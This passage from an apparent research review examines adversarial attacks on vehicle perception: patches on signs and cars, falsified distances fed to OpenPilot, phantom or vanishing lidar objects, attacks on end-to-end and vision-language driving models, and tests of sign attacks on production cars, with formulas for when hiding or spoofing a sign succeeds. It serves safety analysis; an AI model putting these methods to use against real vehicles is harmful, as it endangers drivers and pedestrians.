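Running the extra detectors also takes time. On a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, the ordinary detector processed about 67 frames a second and the first mode 5.4. The second mode processed about 69 without an attack and an average of 14 during one. To test whether slower processing would lead to more missed stops, the researchers reduced the rate to between 5 and 10 frames a second. At 20 to 30 km/h, both modes still prevented nearly all missed stops. At 40 km/h, the first mode still had no missed stops, but the second missed more signs because the tracker received fewer frames.

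The second mode also has a gap, because it starts the extra detectors only when an object it has already tracked disappears. If the pattern hides the sign from the moment it comes into view, the system never creates a track and the extra detectors never start. Wu and colleagues consider such continuous hiding difficult in practice, but suggest running the extra detectors at regular intervals in case it occurs.

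## Simulated drives with emergency braking and a human driver

The simulated cars that drove towards hidden stop signs had no AEB and no human driver. A few studies have added AEB, a human driver or both, mostly to Level 2 driver-assistance systems. Their results depend heavily on when the AEB brakes and where its data come from.

### How AEB decides when to brake

A typical AEB calculates the time to collision (TTC), which is the distance to the object ahead divided by the closing speed, and brakes when the TTC falls below a threshold. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) simulate an AEB that first warns the driver, then applies 90%, 95% and finally 100% of the braking force.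 The thresholds for these stages rise with the car's speed.

The table applies these rules to a car travelling at 50 mph (22.4 m/s) behind one travelling at 30 mph, so the gap closes at 8.9 metres per second. The braking thresholds come from Chen and colleagues. The warning is based on a driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds and brakes at 4.5 m/s², the rate that Zhou and colleagues use.

| Action | Threshold | TTC | Distance to the car ahead |
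|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.5 s + speed ÷ 4.5 | 7.5 s | 67 m |
| 90% braking | speed ÷ 3.8 | 5.9 s | 53 m |
| 95% braking | speed ÷ 5.8 | 3.9 s | 34 m |
| Full braking | speed ÷ 9.8 | 2.3 s | 20 m |

If both cars hold their speed, the AEB starts braking 1.6 seconds after the warning, before the driver has had time to react.

The AEB intervenes very early, at 53 metres, because its thresholds are based on the time needed to stop completely. At 6 m/s² the car needs less than 7 metres to slow to 30 mph. The AEB would also brake for many slower cars that a driver was about to overtake. The simplified AEB in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) brakes partially below a TTC of 1.6 seconds and fully below 0.6 seconds, which would be at 14 and 5 metres in this example.

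Production cars also seem to brake late. In *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) drove two recent car models towards a stationary dummy car on a test track. The AEB typically sounded a warning about a second before braking, then went almost directly from mild to hard braking when the time to collision was short. A simulated AEB that brakes early may therefore prevent more crashes than a real one would.

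### A false distance to the car ahead

Chen and colleagues tested OpenPilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. They ran it in the MetaDrive simulator at 50 mph, starting 60 or 230 metres behind a slower car. In four scenarios, the lead car held its speed, sped up, slowed down or braked suddenly to a stop. In the other two, another car cut in or the nearer of two lead cars changed lanes. They ran each scenario ten times from each starting distance, which gave 120 runs for each of three types of error, or 360 for each set of safeguards.

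The researchers used fault injection, writing errors directly into the output of OpenPilot's perception. To imitate a patch on the back of the lead car, they took error sizes from the attack by Zhou and colleagues. They added 10 metres to the distance when the lead car was 25 to 80 metres away, 15 metres when it was 20 to 25 metres away, and 38 metres when it was closer than that. A real gap of 19 metres appeared as 57 metres.

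Without safeguards, all 120 runs with a false distance ended in a crash. The car hit the one ahead in 82.5% of them, and left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in the rest. The error was not responsible for every crash, since 12 of 120 runs of the same scenarios without any error also ended in one, ten of them in the scenario where the lead car braked to a stop.

The table shows the share of crashes that each set of safeguards prevented. The command limits copy a check in OpenPilot's hardware, which restricts acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s².

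| Safeguards | False distance | False steering | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB using the corrupted data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| AEB with an independent source | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver reacting in 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and AEB using the corrupted data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, limits and AEB with an independent source | 100% | 53% | 52% |

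The way these crashes developed helps explain the difference between 19% and 100%. In the example that Chen and colleagues describe, the car kept approaching the lead car because the distance between them appeared long. At about 2 metres, OpenPilot stopped detecting the lead car and accelerated into it.

Suppose the car is 3.8 metres behind the lead car and closing at 1 metre per second. The TTC is 3.8 seconds, which is just low enough for an AEB with correct data to brake, and the car needs less than 10 centimetres of the gap to match the lead car's speed. With 38 metres added to the distance, the TTC appears to be about 42 seconds, so the AEB does not brake. This is a common-cause failure, because the cruise control and the AEB both rely on the same false distance.

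The 100% result depends on a second source that the attack could not affect and on an AEB that brakes early. It also comes from only 12 situations, each repeated ten times.

### How much an independent source helps

Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They assumed an attacker who could alter camera images inside the car, and ran an older version of OpenPilot in the CARLA simulator. The car approached a slower vehicle at 60 mph while the attack made that vehicle appear farther away.

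Without safeguards, all 1,000 runs ended in a collision. With a simulated driver and command limits, 82.6% did. Adding an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that used the same altered images made no difference, but an AEB system with its own unaltered camera reduced the rate to 48.7%.

The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to gradual changes in the car's motion, which delayed the AEB until there was too little time left. This is hard to understand given their published thresholds, which make their AEB brake even earlier than the one Chen and colleagues used. If a car were closing at 1 metre per second on another travelling at 35 mph, the AEB would start braking about 6 metres away, which is ample room. The AEB had prevented every collision in its own trials, but those only covered speeds up to 58 km/h (36 mph), so they may not have revealed problems at 60 mph. The two studies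 also used different simulators and versions of OpenPilot.

The studies agree that an AEB helps little against a false distance if it relies on the same data, but they disagree about how much an independent source helps. Another test by Zhou and colleagues supports the first point. When the attack changed the acceleration commands but not the camera images, an AEB that shared the camera raised the share of prevented collisions from 18.1% to 79.7%.

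The image attack was also tested on a real Lexus running OpenPilot as it approached a moving dummy car built from plastic pipe. The Lexus followed the dummy safely without the attack, but under attack it hit the dummy 1.5 to 2.2 seconds after an AEB warning, before a driver with the assumed reaction time could have responded.

An AEB can also be partly independent, using the same camera but different software. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) added an AEB of this kind to a trained driving model that often failed to slow down for vehicles ahead. The AEB ran a separate object detector on the front camera's images. Averaged over two sets of simulated drives through 150 scenes, the number of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11. Nobody attacked the camera in these drives, and the researchers had tuned the AEB on the same scenes.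 A separate detector can correct the driving model's mistakes, but a dirty lens would affect both.

In the first set of drives, the AEB also increased the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, from 15 to 25. The simulator did not count these collisions as the car's fault. None of the six scenarios that Chen and colleagues describe includes a vehicle following the car, so their prevention rates leave out this risk.

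### When safeguards conflict

For their second type of error, Chen and colleagues changed the steering curve by 3% while the car drove over a patch on the road. Without safeguards, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in every run. AEB does not steer, but it prevented about 40% of these crashes because the car was also approaching the lead car fast enough to trigger braking and stopped before leaving its lane. The two AEB versions performed almost equally because the distance data were correct in this test.

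The third test combined both errors. A driver alone prevented 69% of crashes, but the driver, command limits and AEB together prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the AEB's priority over the driver. Most of these crashes were lane departures, which a driver can prevent by steering but an AEB usually can't.

Their figures don't establish this. Without AEB, the driver and command limits prevented only 38% of crashes, so the drop from 69% occurred before AEB was added, and adding it improved the result. They did not test the driver and AEB without the command limits, which would have isolated the conflict. The paper also doesn't explain why the limits did so much harm in this test and so little when only the steering was wrong.

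Another odd result is that the driver prevented more crashes with both errors than with either one alone. This may be because the false distance made the driver brake more often, and a slower car takes longer to leave its lane. The simulated driver braked in 64% of runs with both errors and in 30% with the steering error alone.

As a safeguard, the researchers trained a neural network to take over when OpenPilot's commands differed too much from the network's predictions. With a false distance, collisions with the car ahead fell from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but crashes to the side rose from 17.5% to 65.8%.

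A production car may suppress its AEB when the driver steers, because it treats steering as a sign that the driver is in control. Cellina and colleagues therefore told their test drivers to steer as little as possible. They also compared 7 successful AEB runs with 5 in which the test driver had to swerve. Relative to its average, the approach speed varied about six times as much in the failed runs as in the successful ones. The researchers suspect that the cars treated the uneven speed as driver intervention, but 12 runs are too few to establish the cause. A simulation in which AEB always overrides the driver would not reproduce this kind of failure.

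### The simulated driver

Both OpenPilot studies model the driver with fixed rules. The driver brakes after a collision warning, unexpected acceleration or an unsafe following distance, always with the same delay. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the driver notices any of these signs within a hundredth of a second and then takes 2.5 seconds to act. Real drivers vary much more, and someone looking at a phone may not respond at all.

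Chen and colleagues repeated their tests with reaction times from 1 to 3.5 seconds and no other safeguards. Shortening the reaction time from 2.5 seconds to one second raised the share of crashes prevented from 48% to 78% with false steering, but only from 40% to 53% with a false distance. At 2.5 seconds, the driver never braked in about a third of the runs with a false distance, because nothing had prompted a reaction.

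How easily the driver notices an attack can matter more than reaction time. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the driver could see the camera image on a screen and would brake if the alteration was strong enough. A cruder attack caused 534 collisions in 1,000 runs without safeguards, but none with the driver present. The subtler attack caused collisions in 82.6% of runs if the driver noticed only average changes above 1.5%, in 20.4% if the threshold was 1%, and in none if it was 0.5%.

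The researchers also showed videos of the attacks to 30 people sitting in a parked car. With the two subtlest versions, nobody said they would take over. This supports the assumption that drivers would miss the altered image, but it does not show when they would notice that a moving car was getting too close to the one ahead.

### Vanishing cars and phantoms

If an object's distance is wrong, the AEB still has an object to track. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a simulation study by Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, also removed real objects and added false ones. The simulated car had no human driver. It used lidar, a simple tracker, cruise control and an AEB that braked when the TTC fell below 1.2 seconds.

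In the highway runs mentioned earlier, disappearances of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of cases, and the minimum TTC fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were rarer, but the car came within a metre of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally. The paper does not state the tracker's retention limit. With a limit of one second, as in Autoware, the tracker could have bridged many of these gaps.

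Phantom objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. The car hit nothing, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards. When detections appeared and disappeared from frame to frame, the car alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. In normal driving, the AEB intervened in 6.1% of runs, although the lowest time to collision was 1.6 seconds, above the 1.2-second threshold for intervening. The paper gives 6.0 m/s² as the hardest emergency braking in normal driving, but then reports that 4.8% of normal cases exceeded 6.5 m/s². The mechanisms are plausible, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. The researchers also chose which errors to simulate, so the percentages do not show how often a real attack would remove a car from the perception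 output for 0.4 seconds.

### What it costs to wait for confirmation

Ganiuly and colleagues then required an object to appear in three consecutive frames before the AEB could brake, which reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. This is consistent with how brief the phantoms were, since 72.6% of those that had triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds. An attacker who could sustain a phantom for longer would get past the rule.

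The paper gives neither the frame rate nor the delay that the rule caused. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames after the first would take 0.2 seconds. This delay has no effect if the object has been in view for some time, because the object has met the requirement long before the TTC reaches the threshold. The delay matters when an object appears late or returns after a gap.

Suppose a stationary car comes into view 27 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 mph, so the TTC is 1.2 seconds. If the moving car brakes at once at 6 m/s², it hits the stationary car at about 30 mph. If it brakes 0.2 seconds later, it hits at about 34 mph.

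*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a last-resort brake that also waits for several consecutive scans before acting. In simulated crossing traffic, the system braked needlessly in 1.12% of harmless encounters but failed to brake in 24.2% of avoidable collisions. When a lead car braked, the system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable conflicts. Braking also depends on other conditions, so waiting does not account for all the missed collisions.

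Hiratsuka and colleagues faced the same choice when they set their AEB's thresholds. They replayed recordings of 41 front collisions and 62 drives without incident. With the most sensitive settings they compared, the AEB would have braked at least a second before 36 of the collisions, but also needlessly in 38 of the other drives. With the settings they chose, it would have braked that early before 29 of the collisions and needlessly in 19 of the other drives.

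Ganiuly and colleagues also tested a safeguard that slowed the car whenever its detections became unstable. When a real object disappeared from the detections on the highway, this reduced collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs. It also made journeys 6.8% longer. Unlike the three-frame rule, it gives the car more time to react when the detections miss a real object.

### Comparing types of error

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared six types of perception error in one situation, a car crossing a junction without traffic lights while five vehicles on the other road had the right of way. They injected the errors, which they call hallucinations, between perception and control. They ran 8,695 simulations without an injected error and 9,661 with the injection switched on.

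The injected errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision (the ratio of runs with a collision to runs without one). Missing a vehicle multiplied the odds by 5.2, and a blind area in the car's view by 4.9. Rotating the apparent positions of vehicles multiplied the odds by 2.5, and phantom vehicles by 2.2. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Scaling the distances up or down had no statistically significant effect.

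The effect of an error depended on which vehicle it concerned. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle in the line multiplied the odds of a collision by about 6, while doing the same with the third vehicle reduced the odds to about a quarter of the normal level. The researchers attribute this to the speeds and starting positions in their scenario.

The comparison with normal runs has a serious problem, because the two sets of simulations must have differed in some way other than the injected errors. In about half of the runs with injection switched on, the software determined at random, once at the start, whether the error would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, only about 18% of these runs can have contained an error. The average minimum distance to another vehicle across all of these runs was still 1.73 metres shorter than the 8.62 metres in normal runs. If the runs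 without an error had matched the normal ones, the average minimum distance in the runs with an error would have been less than zero, which is impossible.

Comparing only the runs with error injection switched on avoids this problem. In those runs, the odds of a collision rose steadily with the probability of an error, from 0.64 times the normal level at 1% to 8.5 times at 50%. This is good evidence that frequent errors were dangerous for this car.

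However, the car was simple. Its controller looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach the junction at the right moment. The paper describes neither automatic emergency braking nor a human driver who could have stopped the car if another vehicle turned out to be in the way.

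## Driving models without a separate tracker

Most of the software tested so far keeps a list of tracked objects, and rules such as H and R determine how long an error stays on it. An end-to-end driving model has no explicit list. One neural network takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and the route, and produces the path to follow over the next few seconds. Engineers therefore can't look up whether the network has lost a pedestrian, or set a retention limit to prevent it. Only experiments can show whether such a model still tolerates brief errors, and most of the experiments described here date from 2026.

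### What takes the tracker's place

Many of these models receive earlier frames along with the current one. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines front-camera images from three moments, half a second apart, into one overhead map of the surroundings. If something hides a pedestrian in the newest image, the two older images can still show her. Once she has been hidden for more than a second, she is missing from all three. Autoware's tracker keeps an undetected object for about as long by default, but its limit is a fixed rule, whereas training determines how much an older frame affects the driving model's path. GatedVLA, the model to which Hiratsuka and colleagues added AEB, uses two frames only 0.1 seconds apart, so a disturbance lasting two frames can affect both.

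The models also replace their plans often. Several of the experiments below use AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and renders new camera images as the car moves. According to *Argus* (2026), one track of AlpaSim's 2026 challenge takes a new plan every 0.5 seconds, and the simulator's own controller steers and brakes to follow it. GatedVLA replans at the same rate. If one plan is wrong and the next images are clean, the error lasts half a second. A car that wrongly accelerates at 2 m/s² gains 1 metre per second in that time and travels only 25 centimetres too far. But a car that brakes half a second late at 50 km/h needs nearly 7 more metres to stop.

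The controller smooths some differences between successive plans, because a car cannot change speed or direction instantly. Hiratsuka and colleagues tried to smooth them further by averaging each new plan with up to three earlier ones. If they measured a plan's age in replanning steps, the newest plan had 46% of the weight, so one bad plan would lose more than half its effect but continue to influence the car for another 1.5 seconds. The averaging brought no clear gain in ordinary simulated drives.

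A model can also rely on the car's own recent motion. When Hiratsuka and colleagues replaced GatedVLA's images with black frames, the average error in its predicted position 2.5 seconds ahead rose only from 1.02 to 1.56 metres. Relying on past motion keeps the path steady when the images are briefly bad, but it is dangerous when the car needs to brake. In 64% of GatedVLA's front collisions without AEB, the last plan before impact did not slow the car. The researchers suspect the model relied too heavily on past motion.

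### Pedestrians mistaken for a stop sign

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested whether false detections would make an end-to-end model stop unnecessarily. The model, SimLingo, describes the scene in words and converts the description into driving commands. In the CARLA simulator, they removed the stop sign from a junction and placed pedestrians on the pavement, wearing shirts with a picture of a red flower altered to make the model report a stop sign. They counted an attack as successful if the car stopped completely while the model was reporting a stop sign. The tests were closed-loop, with ten runs for each condition.

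With one pedestrian, the altered picture made the model report stop signs more often but never made the car stop. The average number of stop-sign reports per run rose from 10.1 to 18.2 when the pedestrian stood still and from 7.0 to 11.4 when the pedestrian walked. The researchers then divided the picture between two pedestrians.

| Clothing | Stops in 10 runs, one pedestrian standing or walking | Stops in 10 runs, two standing | Stops in 10 runs, two walking |
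|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shirts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unaltered flower picture | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Altered flower picture | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Whether the pair walked or stood still made the clearest difference. Across all the clothing tested, including shirts with only half of a picture, walking pairs stopped the car in 19 of 70 runs and standing pairs in none. The altered picture produced slightly more false reports on a standing pair (25.8 per run) than on a walking pair (22.3), so the number of false reports does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the walking pair stayed in view for longer, so repeated reports slowed the car before it reached the junction.

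The evidence that the alteration mattered is much weaker. The difference between five stops for the altered flower and three for the unaltered one could easily be chance. Even the difference between five stops and the single stop for ordinary shirts would arise by chance about one time in seven.

The attack with a single pedestrian may also have failed because the picture was too small. It succeeded when the researchers enlarged the pedestrian until the picture was as big as a real stop sign. The study therefore does not show that SimLingo is generally robust to false signs.

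*AD²* reached a less reassuring conclusion from closed-loop tests of attacks on two other end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser. The attacks blurred or distorted whole camera images, or added false objects to them, while the other sensors worked normally. Some attacks affected every frame, and others only every 4th or 11th. At 20 frames a second, the longest interval was about half a second, yet the paper concludes that intermittent disturbances were enough to cause severe failures.

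In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations, so a car that stopped for good after 11 metres of the 1,130-metre route would also lose 99% of its score. The score alone therefore does not distinguish models that crashed from models that failed to move. All the tests also used the same route.

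### Many deviations, few extra collisions

*ReasonBreak* measured both path changes and collisions. It tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which produce written reasoning along with a path, on 50 reconstructed drives in AlpaSim. The attack corrupted the models' text input with scrambled words, random capitals and wrong characters. The study shows how often a disturbed path leads to a crash, but it doesn't test perception errors because the attack didn't change the camera images.

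The attack counted as successful if it briefly increased the car's average distance from the recorded path by more than a set amount. It succeeded in 72% of drives with Alpamayo 1 (36 drives) and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. With Alpamayo 1, successful attacks added only about three or four collisions. A car can leave its intended path without hitting anything if there is room around it. The increase in collisions is a net change, so the attack could have caused more new collisions than this if it also prevented others.

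The attack changed the path less often in an open-loop test on 195 recorded samples, with success rates of 34% and 12%. The researchers tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text in this test and counted a success if any of them worked, whereas the closed-loop attack used only one random version at each step. The two tests defined success differently, but the higher closed-loop rates are consistent with small deviations accumulating as the car drives.

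### Tests on recorded scenes

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the best. The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a plan made from recorded images against recorded traffic. The planner receives no new images while the simulated car follows the plan, so it cannot correct a mistake by replanning.

The researchers digitally added a patch covering about half of each target vehicle in the images. They assumed the attacker had full access to the planner. The table gives the share of scenes in which the chosen path led to an at-fault collision.

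| Planner | No patch | Random pattern | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The random pattern is a useful control because it shows that covering part of a vehicle was not enough to cause most of these collisions. It also casts doubt on the paper's attack success rate, which was 42% to 55% for the random pattern and 51% to 69% for the adversarial patch, even though only the patch had much effect on collisions.

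A moving car might correct some of these plans half a second later, or it might choose another unsafe path because the patch would still be on the vehicle ahead. NAVSIM cannot show which would happen.

How long the failure lasts matters here, and Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) measured this for three vision-language models in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*. The models take in images and recommend an action in words. In one scenario in the CARLA simulator, a car travelling at 30 km/h approached a pedestrian crossing, with a patch on a bus shelter. In the other, the car travelled at 85 km/h past a billboard with a patch meant to make the model recommend turning towards a concrete barrier.

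With the patch, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it. The longest unbroken run of failures averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the model and scenario, which is roughly 3 to 4 seconds with frames half a second apart. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring agreement across three to five frames would not stop the attack. If the failures also continued between the sampled frames, they would outlast a two-second retention limit.

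The duration is uncertain, though. The billboard is visible over 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds, enough time for about seven frames at that spacing. The paper reports 8 to 12 frames per run, so either the car was slower or the frames were closer together than stated.

Fernandez and colleagues call their tests closed-loop, but they counted the actions the models recommended in extracted frames and did not report collisions. Their results show that a patch can mislead these models for many frames in a row, but not what a car acting on the recommendations would have done.

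Recognising the pedestrian did not guarantee a safe recommendation either. Under attack, one model, LeapVAD, mentioned a pedestrian in 48.2% of frames at the crossing but recommended the unsafe action in 68.4%, so it must have done both in at least a sixth of the frames. However, the researchers searched the descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", so some of these mentions may refer only to the crossing.

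### Checking the path before the car follows it

Bouzidi and colleagues point out that none of the four planners checks its chosen path against a separate safety rule. The model in *AXE* has such a check, which penalises paths that leave the road or overlap with detected objects. But the check uses the model's own perception, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a path through an undetected object can still pass it. The same common-cause failure occurred in the OpenPilot simulations, where AEB relied on the corrupted distance.

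Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, found a similar limit when they added safeguards to a camera-only planner. In most of its failures, the planner left the road, often by a few tens of centimetres, at places where the model's own map still showed road. Checking the path against that map could correct only a minority of the failures.

The researchers tested the safeguards in closed loop on 3,625 five-second scenes. Simple rules, such as stopping behind a vehicle ahead, reduced the number of scenes with an at-fault collision or road departure from 103 to 90. They also lowered the average score from 0.936 to 0.924, because the car sometimes waited when a human driver would have moved off. The full system reduced the number of scenes to 45, mainly because the researchers had trained a second path generator to stay away from the road edge.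 At-fault collisions fell only from 11 to 7. The full system also raised the score to 0.957, mostly through rules that let a waiting or slowly rolling car move off sooner. The tests included no attacks on the cameras, so they show how the safeguards handle ordinary errors.

### Retuning a camera-based emergency brake

The AEB that Hiratsuka and colleagues added to GatedVLA in November 2026 is more independent because it has its own object detector, though it shares the front camera. It estimates an obstacle's distance from the position of the bottom of the obstacle's bounding box in the image, assuming a flat road. It then calculates the deceleration needed to avoid a collision, allowing for a 2.5-metre gap and a 0.4-second delay.

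The researchers first tuned the AEB on recordings of earlier simulated drives. With an early setting, it would have braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but also in 29 of 46 incident-free runs.

Cars parked at the kerb caused most of the false alarms. When the camera sees a parked car at an angle, the box around it is wider than the space between its wheels, so one corner can appear to stick out into the ego vehicle's path. The researchers made three main changes:

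- The AEB used only the central 40% of the box's bottom edge.
- It looked for obstacles within 1.3 metres of the centre of the planned path, instead of 1.6.
- It braked when the required deceleration exceeded 3 m/s², instead of 2.

The last change makes the car brake later. With the same gap and delay, a car closing at 10 metres per second would start braking about 23 metres from the obstacle instead of 31.

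With the final setting, the share of clean runs with false braking fell from 63% to 31%, although the two samples differed. The share of collisions in which the AEB would have braked at least a second before impact fell from 93% to 71%. These figures come from open-loop replays.

In the closed-loop drives, the AEB cut the number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11. The average score rose from 0.517 to 0.599, a gain of 0.082 (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.143).

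Twelve scenes in the first set of drives still ended in an at-fault collision. In six of them, the obstacle was about 2 metres to the side and entered the detection zone too late or not at all, because the zone had been narrowed to reduce false alarms.

Adding the AEB also gave the system a small tracker. At ten frames a second, the AEB needs at least six distance measurements to estimate closing speed, and it starts over after one missed detection or a jump of more than 4 metres. In effect, H is 6 and R is 1. If the detector has a 10% chance of missing a vehicle in each frame, independently of other frames, the chance of six detections in a row is 53%. In one of the remaining collisions, a jump in the estimated distance reset the track, and the car did not brake until about half a second before impact.

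In the first set of drives, 35 scenes had an at-fault collision without AEB. With AEB, 9 of these became fully successful, but in 11 another vehicle hit the car from behind, which AlpaSim does not count as the car's fault. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces the base model for GatedVLA, cautions against relying on AlpaSim scores alone, because a nearly stationary car causes few collisions but following traffic can still hit it.

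The simulator may produce too many rear-end collisions if following vehicles repeat their recorded movements and cannot brake. *AETHER* (2026) compared replayed traffic with traffic that reacts to the car, using four other driving models. With replayed traffic, 98% of the vehicle collisions that were not the car's fault were rear-end collisions, and the car had braked harder than 4 m/s² shortly before only 6% of them. Collisions that were not the car's fault were much less common when the traffic could react. Real drivers would probably avoid some of the rear-end collisions in the AEB trials too, but GatedVLA's AEB can brake at up to 8 m/s², which gives the driver behind less time to respond.

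## Tests on real vehicles

Carmakers keep their perception software closed, so outside researchers can usually only show a production car something and watch how it responds. What they can learn about danger depends heavily on whether they watch the dashboard or the brakes.

### Altered signs and four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years to test attacks that hide traffic signs from a car's recognition system. The four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the researchers did not reveal which ones they used. Each car recognises certain signs with a camera and displays them to the driver.

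The team reproduced three attacks from earlier research: the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, SIB and FTE. Their inventors had found in outdoor tests that all three also worked on detectors they were not designed for. An attacker can't inspect a production car's software, so the team computed each pattern against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and then tested it on the cars.

The car that the paper calls C1 displays only stop signs, C3 and C4 display only speed limits, and C2 displays both. Testing these five pairings of car and sign with three attacks and two detectors gave 30 combinations. For each combination, the researchers drove the car towards the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or while passing a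 speed limit sign.

The cars displayed unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid the sign and two hid it in all three runs.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar detectors, according to its inventors | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

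Both successful attacks were against C2's stop-sign recognition. They failed on the same sign when the team computed them against the other public detector, and no attack hid the speed limit sign from C2. FTE failed on all four cars, although it had the best record on unfamiliar detectors and its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car of an unnamed model.

The success rate fell from 51.6% to 6.7% partly because the first figure measures component-level success and the second measures system-level success. These two measures also differed sharply in the 2023 stop-sign simulations.

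Three runs per combination are also few, since an attack that works half of the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three. But if many of the attacks had worked some of the time, the 84 runs of the 28 failed combinations should have included a few successes, and there were none. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per combination would take over ten hours for each car, and the light would change too much in that time for a fair comparison.

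They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because they counted every car sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands, and assumed that all of a brand's models recognise signs in the same way.

### Signs remembered by location

The researchers then investigated why the attacks had failed so often. They parked each car, showed it a normal sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even after one second of viewing and a 60-second wait. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot, and C2's stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed. C1 had lost the stop sign from memory in every run, even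 after the shortest wait of 20 seconds.

This memory ends at a certain place, whereas a tracker's retention limit is a length of time. The memory can't have come from a map, because the signs stood on the roof only for the tests.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed, but their results only partly support this. C1 has no such memory for stop signs and still resisted all six combinations tested on it, while C2 has the memory and was the only car to miss a sign. C1 must have had some other protection, perhaps a detector that the patterns did not affect. The memory also cannot help if the car never detects the sign. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so the two successful attacks must have prevented any lasting detection for however much of that time the sign was within the camera's range.

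### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

With this kind of memory, an attack that hides a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could store the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attack never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half, for an average success rate of 50%. It always fails to hide a sign, because the car stores the sign in the far half, but it always succeeds in creating a false sign, because the car stores the false sign in the near half.

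Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures of success. They divide an approach of d metres into n equal bands of distance and write f₁, f₂ and so on for the share of frames in each band in which the attack works. If the car travels at speed v and takes t seconds to store a sign, it has k = d/(n·v·t) opportunities to do so in each band. The chances that the attack succeeds against the whole system are then:

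hiding a sign: f₁^k × f₂^k × … × fₙ^k

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − f₁)^k × (1 − f₂)^k × … × (1 − fₙ)^k

Suppose a sign is in view for three seconds, the car takes one second to store it, and an attack works in 80% of frames at every distance. The attack then has a 51% chance (0.8³) of hiding the sign and a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) of creating a false one.

A sign is much harder to hide from a slow car because it stays in view for longer. If the three seconds in this example are for a car at 30 mph, the sign is in view for 18 seconds at 5 mph, and the chance of hiding it throughout falls to 0.8¹⁸, or about 2%. Hiding a sign was therefore harder in the tests on the car park roof than it would be on a normal road, and some of the 28 failed combinations might work on a faster car.

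The researchers applied the hiding measure to outdoor recordings of the three attacks, each against the detector it was designed for.

| Attack | Average share of frames in which it hid the sign | Success with memory by location |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
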